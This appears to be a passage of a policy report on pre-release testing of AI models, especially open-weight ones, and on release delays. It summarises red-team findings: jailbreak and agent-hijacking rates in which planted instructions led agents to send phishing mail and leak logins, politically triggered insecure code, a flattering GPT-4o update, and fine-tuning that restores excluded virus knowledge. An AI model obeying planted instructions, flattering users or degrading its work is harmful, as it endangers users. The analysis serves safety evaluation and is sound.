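| October 2025 | Evo 2 | Further training restored some knowledge that its developers had excluded | Academics, with the weights | 8 months | Choose different safeguards next time |

Stable Diffusion, which turns written descriptions into images, came out in August 2022. Its developers had trained it on part of LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion links to captioned images. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list linked to more than a thousand confirmed images of child sexual abuse, and probably to many others. The investigation took about three months. Researchers mainly compared digital fingerprints of the pictures with those of known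 abuse images, so they didn't have to view the pictures themselves, and child protection specialists confirmed the matches.

This check did not require the finished model. LAION-5B had been public since March 2022, five months before Stable Diffusion's release, and the fingerprinting method was much older, so three months of work could have been completed before the release. Abeba Birhane and colleagues had also warned in 2021 about abusive material in a smaller dataset from the same source.

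LAION took the dataset down after Thiel's report and published a cleaned version the following year, but this did not change the copies of the model that people already had. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child abuse. The illegal training images may not be the main cause, since people have also retrained such models specifically to produce this material.

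CAISI published its tests of three DeepSeek models on 30 September 2025. DeepSeek had released the oldest, R1, in January. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the most secure of the three, R1-0528, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which someone plants malicious instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to obey them as agents on leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over users' login details.

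CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had a political use for these results. The Commerce Secretary presented them as evidence that relying on foreign AI is dangerous, but political framing can't explain a gap between 94% and 8%. By the time of the warning, downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January, so many people already had a copy.

### A fault that depended on who the code was for

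CrowdStrike tested whether an irrelevant detail could make R1 write worse code. It gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied a phrase in the instructions that described who the code was for. Security flaws appeared in 19% of the code when the phrase was left out and in 27.2% when the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is a relative increase of about 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%. Mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to less secure code.

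R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time. In some of those cases it worked out a detailed plan in its reasoning before declining. CrowdStrike ran the weights itself, without any filter that DeepSeek might use on its app, so the refusals must come from the model.

CrowdStrike ran every task five times with each of 121 versions of the instructions, for a total of 30,250 prompts. An AI model graded the results, and it identified insecure code with 91% accuracy on 85 answers that a person had also graded. The evidence for any single phrase is fairly weak, since each version produced only 250 answers. When 120 versions are compared with the plain one, about six would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. But chance would not produce a pattern that matches the topics the Chinese government objects to, so the general pattern is more convincing than the figure for Tibet.

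CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek meant to produce insecure code. It suggests that political training taught the model to associate these groups with something bad, and that this association made its code less secure. CrowdStrike sells security products, so it has an interest in alarming findings about software. Since the weights are public, anyone who doubts the result can repeat the experiment on the same model.

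The main result was public before the full account appeared in November. The OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), an AI incident database entry dated 17 September, describes the experiment.

### Contests and academic tests

OpenAI invited the public to attack gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of its two open-weight models, in a contest with $500,000 in prizes. The contest opened on 5 August 2025, the day OpenAI published the weights, and lasted about three weeks, so OpenAI could use the results only for its next model. If OpenAI had hosted the model and held the contest before publishing the weights, it could have acted on what contestants found, although contestants could not have altered the weights.

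*Mind the Gap* (2025) describes a separate set of attacks on gpt-oss-20b. The researchers drew 50 harmful requests at random from a standard collection and kept the 38 that the model refused when asked directly. They then attacked the model both by itself and while it was working as an agent, and found different weaknesses in the two cases. A team that tests only the bare model can therefore miss faults that appear once someone builds a product on it. The researchers ran the model at its low reasoning setting, so the results may not hold at the higher ones.

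Evo 2 is a model of DNA sequences whose weights the Arc Institute, an American research organisation, published in February 2025. Because such a model might in principle help someone alter a dangerous virus, its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data and confirmed that the released model performed badly on those genomes. In October 2025, a team led by Boyi Wei reported that further training could quickly restore some of the excluded knowledge, though that is still very far from being able to design a virus.

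Casper and colleagues conclude from research on data exclusion in general that leaving out a whole field of science or engineering seems to give lasting protection, but leaving out a niche topic does not. They also warn that developers may not discover that an exclusion has failed until the end of a long training run, and may then have to retrain the model from scratch. A developer who discovers this two weeks before publication can't fix the problem in time, and in practice must either cancel the release or accept the risk.

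Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, according to the European Open Source AI Index, and independent researchers evaluated the model afterwards. They could do this without asking the company, but their findings came too late to affect its decision to publish.

### Late finds in hosted models

Testers also miss faults in hosted models. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o passed its automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it first liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and launched the update. Once users and outsiders recognised that the model was too flattering, OpenAI took about a day to restore the previous version.

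Casper and colleagues contrast the flattering version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew, with gpt-oss-120b, which it could not have withdrawn in the same way. People were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month. If the flattering GPT-4o had been open-weight, the users who enjoyed the flattery would have had little reason to switch to a corrected version, even though they were most at risk from it.

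CAISI found two serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, apparently after the launch. CAISI had early access, which helped it understand how the product worked, and it later attacked the released version. Its staff first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They later combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack and got past those protections about half the time. A sophisticated attacker could then have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in.

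OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it, but finding it was hard. It took experts in both conventional hacking and AI, who kept working on two flaws they had first judged harmless. A short test before launch might well have ended before anyone revised that judgement.

People also keep finding jailbreaks in hosted models, which their developers can at least patch. FAR.AI used hundreds of universal jailbreaks to get past the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

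### Would more time have helped?

A few days of ready-made tests would have caught some of the problems found after release. The clearest example is R1-0528's poor resistance to jailbreaks, since a common technique worked almost every time CAISI tried it. R1's political bias was just as easy to find. CrowdStrike cites a Guardian article about it from 28 January 2025, about a week after the release. DeepSeek could have found both problems in an afternoon, so a longer wait would have helped only if the company had chosen to look for them and cared about the results.

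Quick tests can also be falsely reassuring. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. It then used software that kept adjusting its attacks to the model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed American ones. A developer who stopped after the 31 public attacks would have found no sign that the model could be hijacked.

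Other problems took months of work to find. UK AISI found its later jailbreaks by building on weeks of attacks on earlier versions of the same safeguards, and the early tester of GPT-4 recalled that some of its dangerous abilities emerged only after two months. Wei's team had to build a test of Evo 2's knowledge of viruses before it could measure how much of that knowledge retraining restored. The retraining itself was quick by comparison. A developer that already had such a test could run it in days, so most of the work can be done before the final model exists.

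A longer trial of the GPT-4o update with more users might not have exposed its flattery. Users in the trial had responded well to the update, and because people tend to rate flattery highly, more of the same data might have made OpenAI more confident in a bad decision. The testers who sensed that something was wrong already had the useful evidence, and an extra week would have helped only if someone had spent it following up on their doubts.

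The remaining problems went unnoticed because nobody looked for them. A model could answer CrowdStrike's 30,250 prompts in about ten hours if each answer took two minutes and 100 ran at once, so any developer could have run the test before release. The hard part was suspecting that a mention of Tibet might affect the security of a computer program. Missing the abuse images in Stable Diffusion's training data was a worse failure, because researchers had already published a warning about similar data and there was a way to check it.

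For problems like these, adding teams helps more than giving the same team more weeks. Suppose each team has a 2% chance of thinking of the right question, independently of the others. The chance that at least one team asks it is 18% with ten teams and 87% with a hundred. Publishing the weights is a very effective way to bring in a hundred teams, which counts in its favour, but they arrive after the decision to publish. A developer could get some of the same benefit before then by giving many different groups brief hosted access.

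### Who is harmed by a late find

Problems found after launch also differ in how much damage the delay does. Insecure code and hijacked agents mainly hurt people who use the model honestly. Those people want to avoid the fault, so a warning and a better version can reach most of them, though some will never hear the warning, as with any software. For such faults, publishing weights is closer to selling ordinary software than the word "irreversible" suggests.

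Warnings offer little protection against faults that help people do harm, because someone who wants to make abuse images, or to restore a model's knowledge of viruses, will ignore the warning or learn from it. A developer with limited time before publication should therefore first test what a malicious person could do with the weights. By this standard, R1's weakness against jailbreaks mattered less than the 94% figure suggests, because anyone with the weights could have removed its refusals anyway. The hijacking result mattered more to ordinary users, because they had no easy way to add the missing resistance themselves.

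### Why late finds dominate the record

Public cases include few problems caught by testing before launch, but they may understate what testing catches because most early finds never become public. Testers often work under contracts that let the developer approve what they publish, and the government institutes keep some results confidential. In September 2025, both CAISI and UK AISI referred readers to OpenAI's and Anthropic's own posts to learn what their joint work had improved. Those posts are useful, but the companies chose which flaws to describe.

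Suppose 100 models each have one serious fault, and testers catch 90 of the faults before launch. Developers disclose nine of those 90, and outsiders later discover and publish nine of the remaining ten. The public record then contains nine faults found before launch and nine found afterwards, so testing appears to catch half of all faults even though it caught 90% of them.

The early cases that become public also make the developer look good. In every row of the first table, the developer either improved its product or held it back. A company has little reason to publish a case in which testers warned it and it launched anyway. Anthropic deserves some credit for printing Apollo's advice in full, since it must have expected headlines about it. Fortune (2025) noted at the time that critics had recently faulted Google and OpenAI for late or missing model cards. Without a model card, readers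 can't tell whether anyone found a problem.

Gaps in what companies disclose about their testing predate the current models. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) collected six cases of red-teaming from public reports and news stories, covering companies such as Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and noted that industry teams don't disclose all of their methods. Studies that rely on what companies publish will have the same gaps.

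The record of problems found after launch is also biased. Security companies and academics get attention for publishing these problems and concentrate on well-known models, so a fault in an obscure model may stay hidden for years. Criminals who discover a useful fault keep it to themselves. Recent models also look better than they are, because nobody has had time to find the faults that take longer to appear. A problem that takes 16 months to appear could not yet have been found in any model released after August 2025.

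### What the dates say about length

The five delays in the second table average about eight months, but this mostly measures how long it took for somebody to become interested, not how long developers should test. The investigation of LAION-5B took three of the 16 months, and CrowdStrike's prompts may have needed less than a day of computing. A developer who waited eight months without looking for these problems would have published models with the same faults.

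The early cases don't show how long testing should last either, because the developers rarely disclosed when testing began or when the testers found each problem. UK AISI's work with OpenAI gives the best indication of pace, but the only published facts are a start in May, two launches and a total of more than a dozen reports. The cases do support leaving time after the first results. Anthropic needed several rounds of training to deal with the problem that Apollo had noticed, and it ran out of time to deal with another.

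The dates of the individual reports would be much more informative than the total. Suppose, as an invented example, that the institute had sent OpenAI eight reports in the first month, three in the second and one in the third. The number would have fallen by more than 60% each month, and if that continued, testers could expect less than one further report. Four reports in each of the three months would also make twelve, but would give no sign that testers were running out of flaws to report. Developers could publish these dates without describing the flaws.

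## Announced dates, competition and the cost of waiting

If testers are still sending in reports on the announced launch date, the developer has to move the date or publish anyway. Developers have delayed both open-weight and hosted models, but mostly when the delay did them little harm. They also have good reasons not to wait, and for many open-weight models these outweigh the reasons for waiting.

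### OpenAI's open model

OpenAI missed two dates with gpt-oss before publishing it.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| March | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said an open-weight model was coming; the company later aimed for June |
| 10 June | Altman moved the release to later in the summer |
| 10 July | Press reports put the release in the following week |
| 11 July | Altman postponed it for safety tests and gave no new date |
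| 5 August | OpenAI published the weights |

Altman gave a reason unrelated to safety for the first postponement, writing on X that the researchers had done something unexpected and that the result would be worth the wait. A month later he said the team needed more time to test the model and review "high-risk areas", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). He didn't know how long this would take. Aidan Clark, a research leader at the company, said the extra caution was because this model "can't be deprecated".

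The second delay lasted 25 days, 16 of them working days. That would have been just enough for the 14 business days OpenAI allowed for any extra work its outside reviewers proposed, but the company never disclosed what it did in that time or whether the results changed anything. The episode is good evidence that a developer can abandon an announced release date a few days beforehand.

OpenAI had little to lose by delaying gpt-oss. It earned its money from hosted models, gpt-oss was free, and GPT-5 was about to be released. It was under some competitive pressure, though. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, calls the release a strategic response to Chinese open models, and Altman had admitted in January, after DeepSeek's success, that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness. But OpenAI was already months behind its rivals in open models,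 so another month would have made little difference.

### The GPT-4o launch

OpenAI behaved differently with GPT-4o, which was going into ChatGPT, its main product. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that the company's leaders had set a May launch date and that some safety staff felt pressure to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks. The team compressed these tests into one week. One of the newspaper's sources said OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch.

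OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the team that ran the tests told the newspaper that a week had been enough, but that the company was rethinking its approach. Both accounts could be accurate. OpenAI had given red-teamers early versions of GPT-4o since March, so the model had far more than a week of testing. The week covered only the tests meant to determine whether it was too dangerous to release.

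Nobody has shown that those tests missed a danger in GPT-4o. The date mattered because OpenAI would have had almost no time to act on a bad result. OpenAI also presented the model on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference, so a postponement might have let Google get most of the attention that week.

Anthropic had a similar problem the next year. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that in mid-February 2025 senior safety staff told Dario Amodei, the chief executive, that without the right safeguards Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. The model was days from release, and competitors were rushing to release their own models. Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet before the end of the month, so the company had at most two weeks to resolve the concern.

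### Weights on schedule

Chinese developers have mostly kept their dates. Three days after the hosted launch of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, Alibaba, a Moonshot investor, offered an early version of its own large model, Qwen3.8-Max, and promised to publish the weights, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. At the time, Alibaba said only that it would do so "soon", according to TechNode's *Alibaba outlines Qwen3.8 with 2.4 trillion parameters* (2026).

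Alibaba launched the finished model as a hosted service on 3 August. 祝 (2026) reported in a Chinese newspaper article, *阿里正式发布Qwen3.8 其中最大尺寸模型Qwen3.8-Max预计下周开源*, that the weights were expected the following week. Alibaba kept its promise and published them late on 12 August, nine days after the launch, according to 凤凰网's *阿里正式开放Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B模型权重* (2026). It had never before published the weights of a model from its top Max line.

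Outsiders can't tell whether any test result would have made Alibaba miss that date. The company had released no technical report or model card when the newsletter article *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* came out. The hosted version has production features that the published model lacks, so nine days of public use would have been an imperfect trial of the weights even if someone had been watching for problems.

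Z.ai did delay its weights, citing safety. On 14 August it announced that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold the weights back for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Meanwhile it would test and strengthen the model's safeguards, and give access only to selected security partners in controlled environments. The newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the policy of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models best suited to hacking.

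Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws, so it had good reason to expect the danger and could have planned a longer delay. It chose the length before it had the partners' results and seems to have kept to it, since other researchers date the release to August. The two weeks probably did more to warn a few defenders than to help Z.ai decide whether to publish.

### Delays of hosted models

The developers of the strongest hosted models have accepted some longer and less certain delays. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 Sol. The company gave access to about 20 customers approved by the administration and said it expected to widen access in the coming weeks. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) quotes OpenAI's objection that this kind of process shouldn't "become the long-term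 default".

OpenAI agreed to delay GPT-5.6 Sol even though it said the model did not cross its own risk threshold. The government had forced Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 two weeks earlier, so OpenAI had reason to take the request seriously. It could also keep selling access to the approved customers while it waited. An open-weight developer can't do the same, since sending the files to 20 customers would risk a leak like LLaMA's. In any case, the administration later exempted American open models from its reviews.

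On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks. According to the passage of his essay copied in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic moved the start from November to January to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. Two headlines, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) and *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), suggest instead that it delayed a release.

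*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said the pause would last until the company had improved the filters that detect misuse. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it continued testing. The release pause is closer to a longer evaluation window than a delay in training is, because a model that starts training six weeks late will reach testers later, but they may still get only a week with it. The delay would help them if they used it to build tests in advance.

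Some readers doubted that the training delay was much of a sacrifice. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would now spend its computing power on later stages anyway. Outsiders can't rule that out, but the company has given evaluators from METR and other organisations access similar to an employee's, and they may be able to find out. Amodei also promised to extend the delay if safety progress was unsatisfactory by January.

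### What made it possible to wait

| Model | Date or length announced in advance | What happened | What made delay easier or harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | A May launch, fixed by company leaders | Launched in May | Harder: main product, rival's conference next day |
| gpt-oss | June, then mid-July | Postponed twice | Easier: free model, revenue from elsewhere |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Weights the week after the full launch | Published that week | Harder: a rival's weights were already out |
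| GLM-5.3 | Weights after two weeks | Apparently published on schedule | Easier: the company set the delay itself |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Wider access "in the coming weeks" | About 20 customers at first | Easier: government pressure, some sales continued |
| Anthropic's new models | No fixed end to the release pause | Some launches moved back | Easier: a strong market position and new capital |

Anthropic was unusually well placed to delay training its latest model because it had raised $81 billion from its share offering less than two weeks earlier. Its shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). One day's trading in a newly listed company proves little about what caused the rise, but it counts against the assumption that shareholders will always punish a delay.

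Amodei thinks competition can even encourage caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become more interested in the practice. He admits that competition also pushes standards down. His story is self-serving, and it would be easier to believe if rivals had publicly credited Anthropic's example. But Z.ai did introduce access for selected security partners four months after Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview in a similar way.

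Rather than rely on good circumstances, a developer can commit to announcing no release date before the test results and to stating what would stop the release. A useful hosted stage needs the same two commitments. Suppose a developer expects its final checkpoint on the 1st, plans 20 days of tests and has promised the weights on the 21st. If training finishes eight days late, the testers have 12 days. If they find a serious fault after seven days and retraining takes four, they have one day to test the repaired model. Without a public date, the developer could start the 20 days again.

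Companies that host other people's models and chip makers that prepare their software for a new release do need notice, but the developer can give them a week or two once the tests are finished. It can't stop the press from finding out a target date, as happened with gpt-oss, but it can decline to confirm the date and needn't run a countdown like Moonshot's.

The developer might set a stop condition, such as promising not to publish if a fine-tuned version completes a simulated network attack in more than two of ten attempts. Safety staff would then only have to report the result, instead of having to persuade the chief executive a few days before launch that it is bad enough, as Anthropic's staff apparently did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's 2026 release pause has a stated condition, but the company itself decides whether its filters have become good enough. Publishing exact thresholds,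 which OpenAI didn't do for gpt-oss, would make it harder to adjust them afterwards.

Nobody can list every bad result in advance when writing stop conditions, and a developer whose model triggers none of them may feel free to ignore an unexpected warning sign, such as the vague unease OpenAI's testers felt about the flattering GPT-4o. The conditions should therefore set a minimum. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers disliked what they saw, and a developer should remain free to do the same even when its written conditions don't require it.

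### The case against a long wait

All this assumes that a longer wait is worth having. For many open-weight models it isn't.

If a developer's new model is about as good at hacking as GLM-5.2, which is already free to download, delaying the new model's release by three months would deprive attackers of nothing important, but ordinary users would go without its improvements for that time. The developer of such a model should run the quick tests, check that nothing about it is unusually dangerous and publish it.

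The developer with the best open model may not stay ahead for long. Kimi K3's weights came out 41 days after the weaker GLM-5.2, and GLM-5.3 overtook K3 at hacking about a month later. If a developer waits three months and a rival publishes an equally capable model after six weeks, waiting the remaining six weeks prevents almost no harm. The developer will also have lost customers, attention and perhaps staff to the rival. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for about six months, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, and that he thought the decision had "real commercial consequences".

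If cautious developers wait and careless ones don't, people will build their products on the careless developers' models. That does harm, because a well-tested model that arrives late may find few users.

Researchers and defenders also lose out when a release is delayed. Some safety research needs the weights, including some of the work done by UK AISI's model transparency team. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach linked to OpenAI, according to The Next Web. Cisco has released open-weight models that search code for flaws. Security teams often can't send confidential code or details of an attack to another company's servers, so they may prefer a somewhat weaker model they can run themselves.

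Technology companies have repeatedly made this case to policymakers. Miller's *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies urged the US government in July 2026 to avoid broad restrictions on open weights. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) counts 32 signatories, including OpenAI. The signatories accepted that developers lose control of published weights and that altered versions are hard to trace, but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Anthropic's customers had experienced such a failure in June, when Fable 5 went offline.

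The Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, appealed to American lawmakers in December 2026 to preserve access to open-weight models. It argued that many industries benefit from them, partly through lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). UK AISI's figures support the point about cost, though the savings are also available to attackers. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another pair, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28.

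Many of the companies making these appeals, most obviously Nvidia, would profit from more open models, though that doesn't make them wrong. They were arguing against restrictions on access, and a company could sign the July statement and still test its own model for two months before publishing it. Only the points about rivals and lost time are directly relevant to how long testing should last.

AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns that if developers hold back their models and then release much stronger ones later, the public will face a sudden jump in capability with less practice using the intermediate models. The essay also considers the opposite possibility, that the best protection against catastrophic misuse might be to keep public models well behind the private ones that defenders use. It notes that this would take discipline and cost a great deal.

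### How far open models trail

How much waiting can achieve depends partly on how far open models are behind the best closed ones. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that gap at four to seven months for hacking. It matched each open model to the closed models with similar scores and counted the months between their releases.

It used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding flaws in websites. Eighteen needed a technical background but little security experience, and eight needed more than ten years of it. Each model had five attempts per task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

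The second kind of test used simulated networks, including the 32-step corporate attack later used on Kimi K3, with ten runs for each model. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been among the best models at hacking even when it was new. The institute gives this result less weight because it has fewer networks than short tasks. The testers also couldn't tell whether a model that stalled halfway lacked hacking skill or just couldn't keep a long job going.

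The institute thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the most out of them. It also warned that the result doesn't predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made unusually large jumps in April.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists estimates by Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress:

| Estimate | Ability measured | How far open models trailed |
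|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The last figure is for GLM-5.3, a stronger model than any in UK AISI's July comparison. The gap in hacking may have widened because closed models improved sharply in the spring, but the two groups used different tests, which could also explain the difference.

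These gaps run from one release date to another, so they include any time developers spend testing. If every leading open-weight developer tested for two months longer, the gap would grow by about two months, and defenders would have about two more months to use closed models before attackers could get something similar for free. The gap would barely change if only one developer waited.

### Where the case against waiting weakens

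The argument that attackers can already download an equally capable model works for every open-weight model except the strongest one. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) notes that in September 2026 CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Z.ai therefore could not have used this argument for GLM-5.3.

It could have pointed to closed models, which were better still, but an attacker can't use those as freely. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same attacks always failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, and people with the weights can remove trained refusals anyway, so the exact percentages don't matter much. The comparison still shows why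 the existence of a strong hosted model is a poor reason to publish the weights of an equally strong one.

A developer can't always know in advance whether its model will be the strongest when testing ends. It can plan a long testing period and compare its model with others again before publishing the weights. If a rival has released an equivalent model in the meantime, as happened during the testing of gpt-oss, the developer can cut the remaining tests short.

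Developers who base their decisions on each other's releases can also all publish too early. Suppose two companies each have a model stronger than anything free, and each expects the other to publish within a month. Each works out that waiting three months would prevent only one month of misuse, because after that attackers could use the rival's model. Both decide the benefit is too small and publish now. If both had waited, they would have prevented three months of misuse. Wallace and colleagues' warning about small additions also applies here.

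An agreement or a law could solve this problem for the companies it covered. But most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, and no rule on testing periods binds both them and their American rivals. Until one does, a company that waits alone will improve safety less than a calculation based only on its own testing period suggests.

### What defenders do with the time

Defenders have used early access well. Fasano and colleagues report that the organisations with access to Mythos Preview from April 2026 found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before comparable models became available to attackers. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, was one of them. It fixed 423 security bugs that April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

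Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* attributes the increase to both better models and Mozilla's improved techniques for directing them. So the increase isn't all due to Mythos Preview, and a count of bugs doesn't show how many an attacker could have used. Still, Mozilla did about a year's worth of repairs in a month.

Most of the defenders' head start came from the gap between closed and open models. About four months passed between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, and Z.ai's delay added two weeks. An open-weight developer can extend such a head start, but the head start depends on closed developers having shared a similar model with defenders earlier.

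Some defenders can't move as fast as Mozilla. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't. He thinks developers shouldn't publish dangerous capabilities at all. If he is right about hospitals, a few extra weeks of testing won't protect them, and the developer has to choose between a very long wait and not publishing.

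The balance also differs between hacking and biology. AI Futures Notes suggests that defence is probably harder in biology, but that refusals can prevent misuse there without getting in defenders' way. This is useful for hosted models, but the outlook is worse for published weights, because people can remove the refusals and the defences are still weaker.

### GLM-5.3 and Firefox

In October 2026, Epoch AI published an experiment testing what the newest open model, GLM-5.3, could do to software whose makers were already well prepared. Mozilla's security fixes for Firefox become public before users receive them. For *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) asked GLM-5.3 to turn these fixes into working attacks on the current version of the browser. It succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October.

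Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took between 12 and 48 hours. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on the whole Firefox project, much of it on building a realistic test environment. No provider's safeguards stopped them. They spent a similar amount on Google's Chrome browser without a successful attack, though they don't regard this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe.

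Ament and colleagues don't say whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall. They also don't report testing GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 on the same versions of Firefox, so the experiment can't show how much of the danger was new with GLM-5.3. It does show that Firefox was still open to this kind of attack in the autumn, despite the many repairs Mozilla made in April. They mainly advise software makers to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it. Firefox and Chrome already ship updates every week, but that may be too slow when an attack takes two days to build.

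The attacks in this experiment relied partly on a flaw that nobody had made public. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, about two months after the weights came out. A security partner with a test environment ready could have tried the same kind of attack during Z.ai's two-week delay, since a single attempt took no more than two days. Mozilla might then have learned in August, before attackers had the weights, that it needed to deliver its fixes faster.
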